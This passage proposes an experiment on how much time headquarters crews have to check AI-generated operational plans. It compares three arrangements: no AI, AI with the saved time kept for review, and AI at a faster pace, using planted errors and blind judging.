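Both outcomes are possible, given Claude's figures from the second sprint. People took 16 minutes to write three plans, while software wrote ten in eight seconds. If the crew still has 16 minutes, it can spend about 95 seconds checking each of the ten plans, or more than five minutes on each of the best three. If the commander responds to the faster software by sending a new problem every two minutes, the crew has about 11 seconds to check each plan.

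A test could compare three arrangements, with the same kinds of problem and the same planted errors in the source data:

| Arrangement | Time per problem | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 16 minutes | Writes and checks its own plans |
| AI, with the saved time kept for review | 16 minutes | Checks the software's plans |
| AI, at a faster pace | 2 minutes | Checks the software's plans |

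Each crew would work under all three arrangements, with new problems each time, and the order would vary between crews. Officers from outside the programme would judge the final plans without knowing how the crews had produced them. The testers would count the planted errors left in the approved plans and the sound options the crews rejected, and record how the crews spent their time.

If fewer errors survive in the second arrangement than in the first, the AI has freed time and the crew has used it well. If the number doesn't fall, the crew may have used the extra minutes to reread a convincing plan instead of checking its sources. The third arrangement shows what the headquarters loses by using the saved time to work faster. The loss might be small for simple problems, which would make working faster reasonable.

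The testers would then need to observe a field exercise in which the commander, not the test team, sets the pace. If crews catch most errors when they have 16 minutes but usually get only three during the exercise, the commander should plan on the results from tests that gave crews three minutes.
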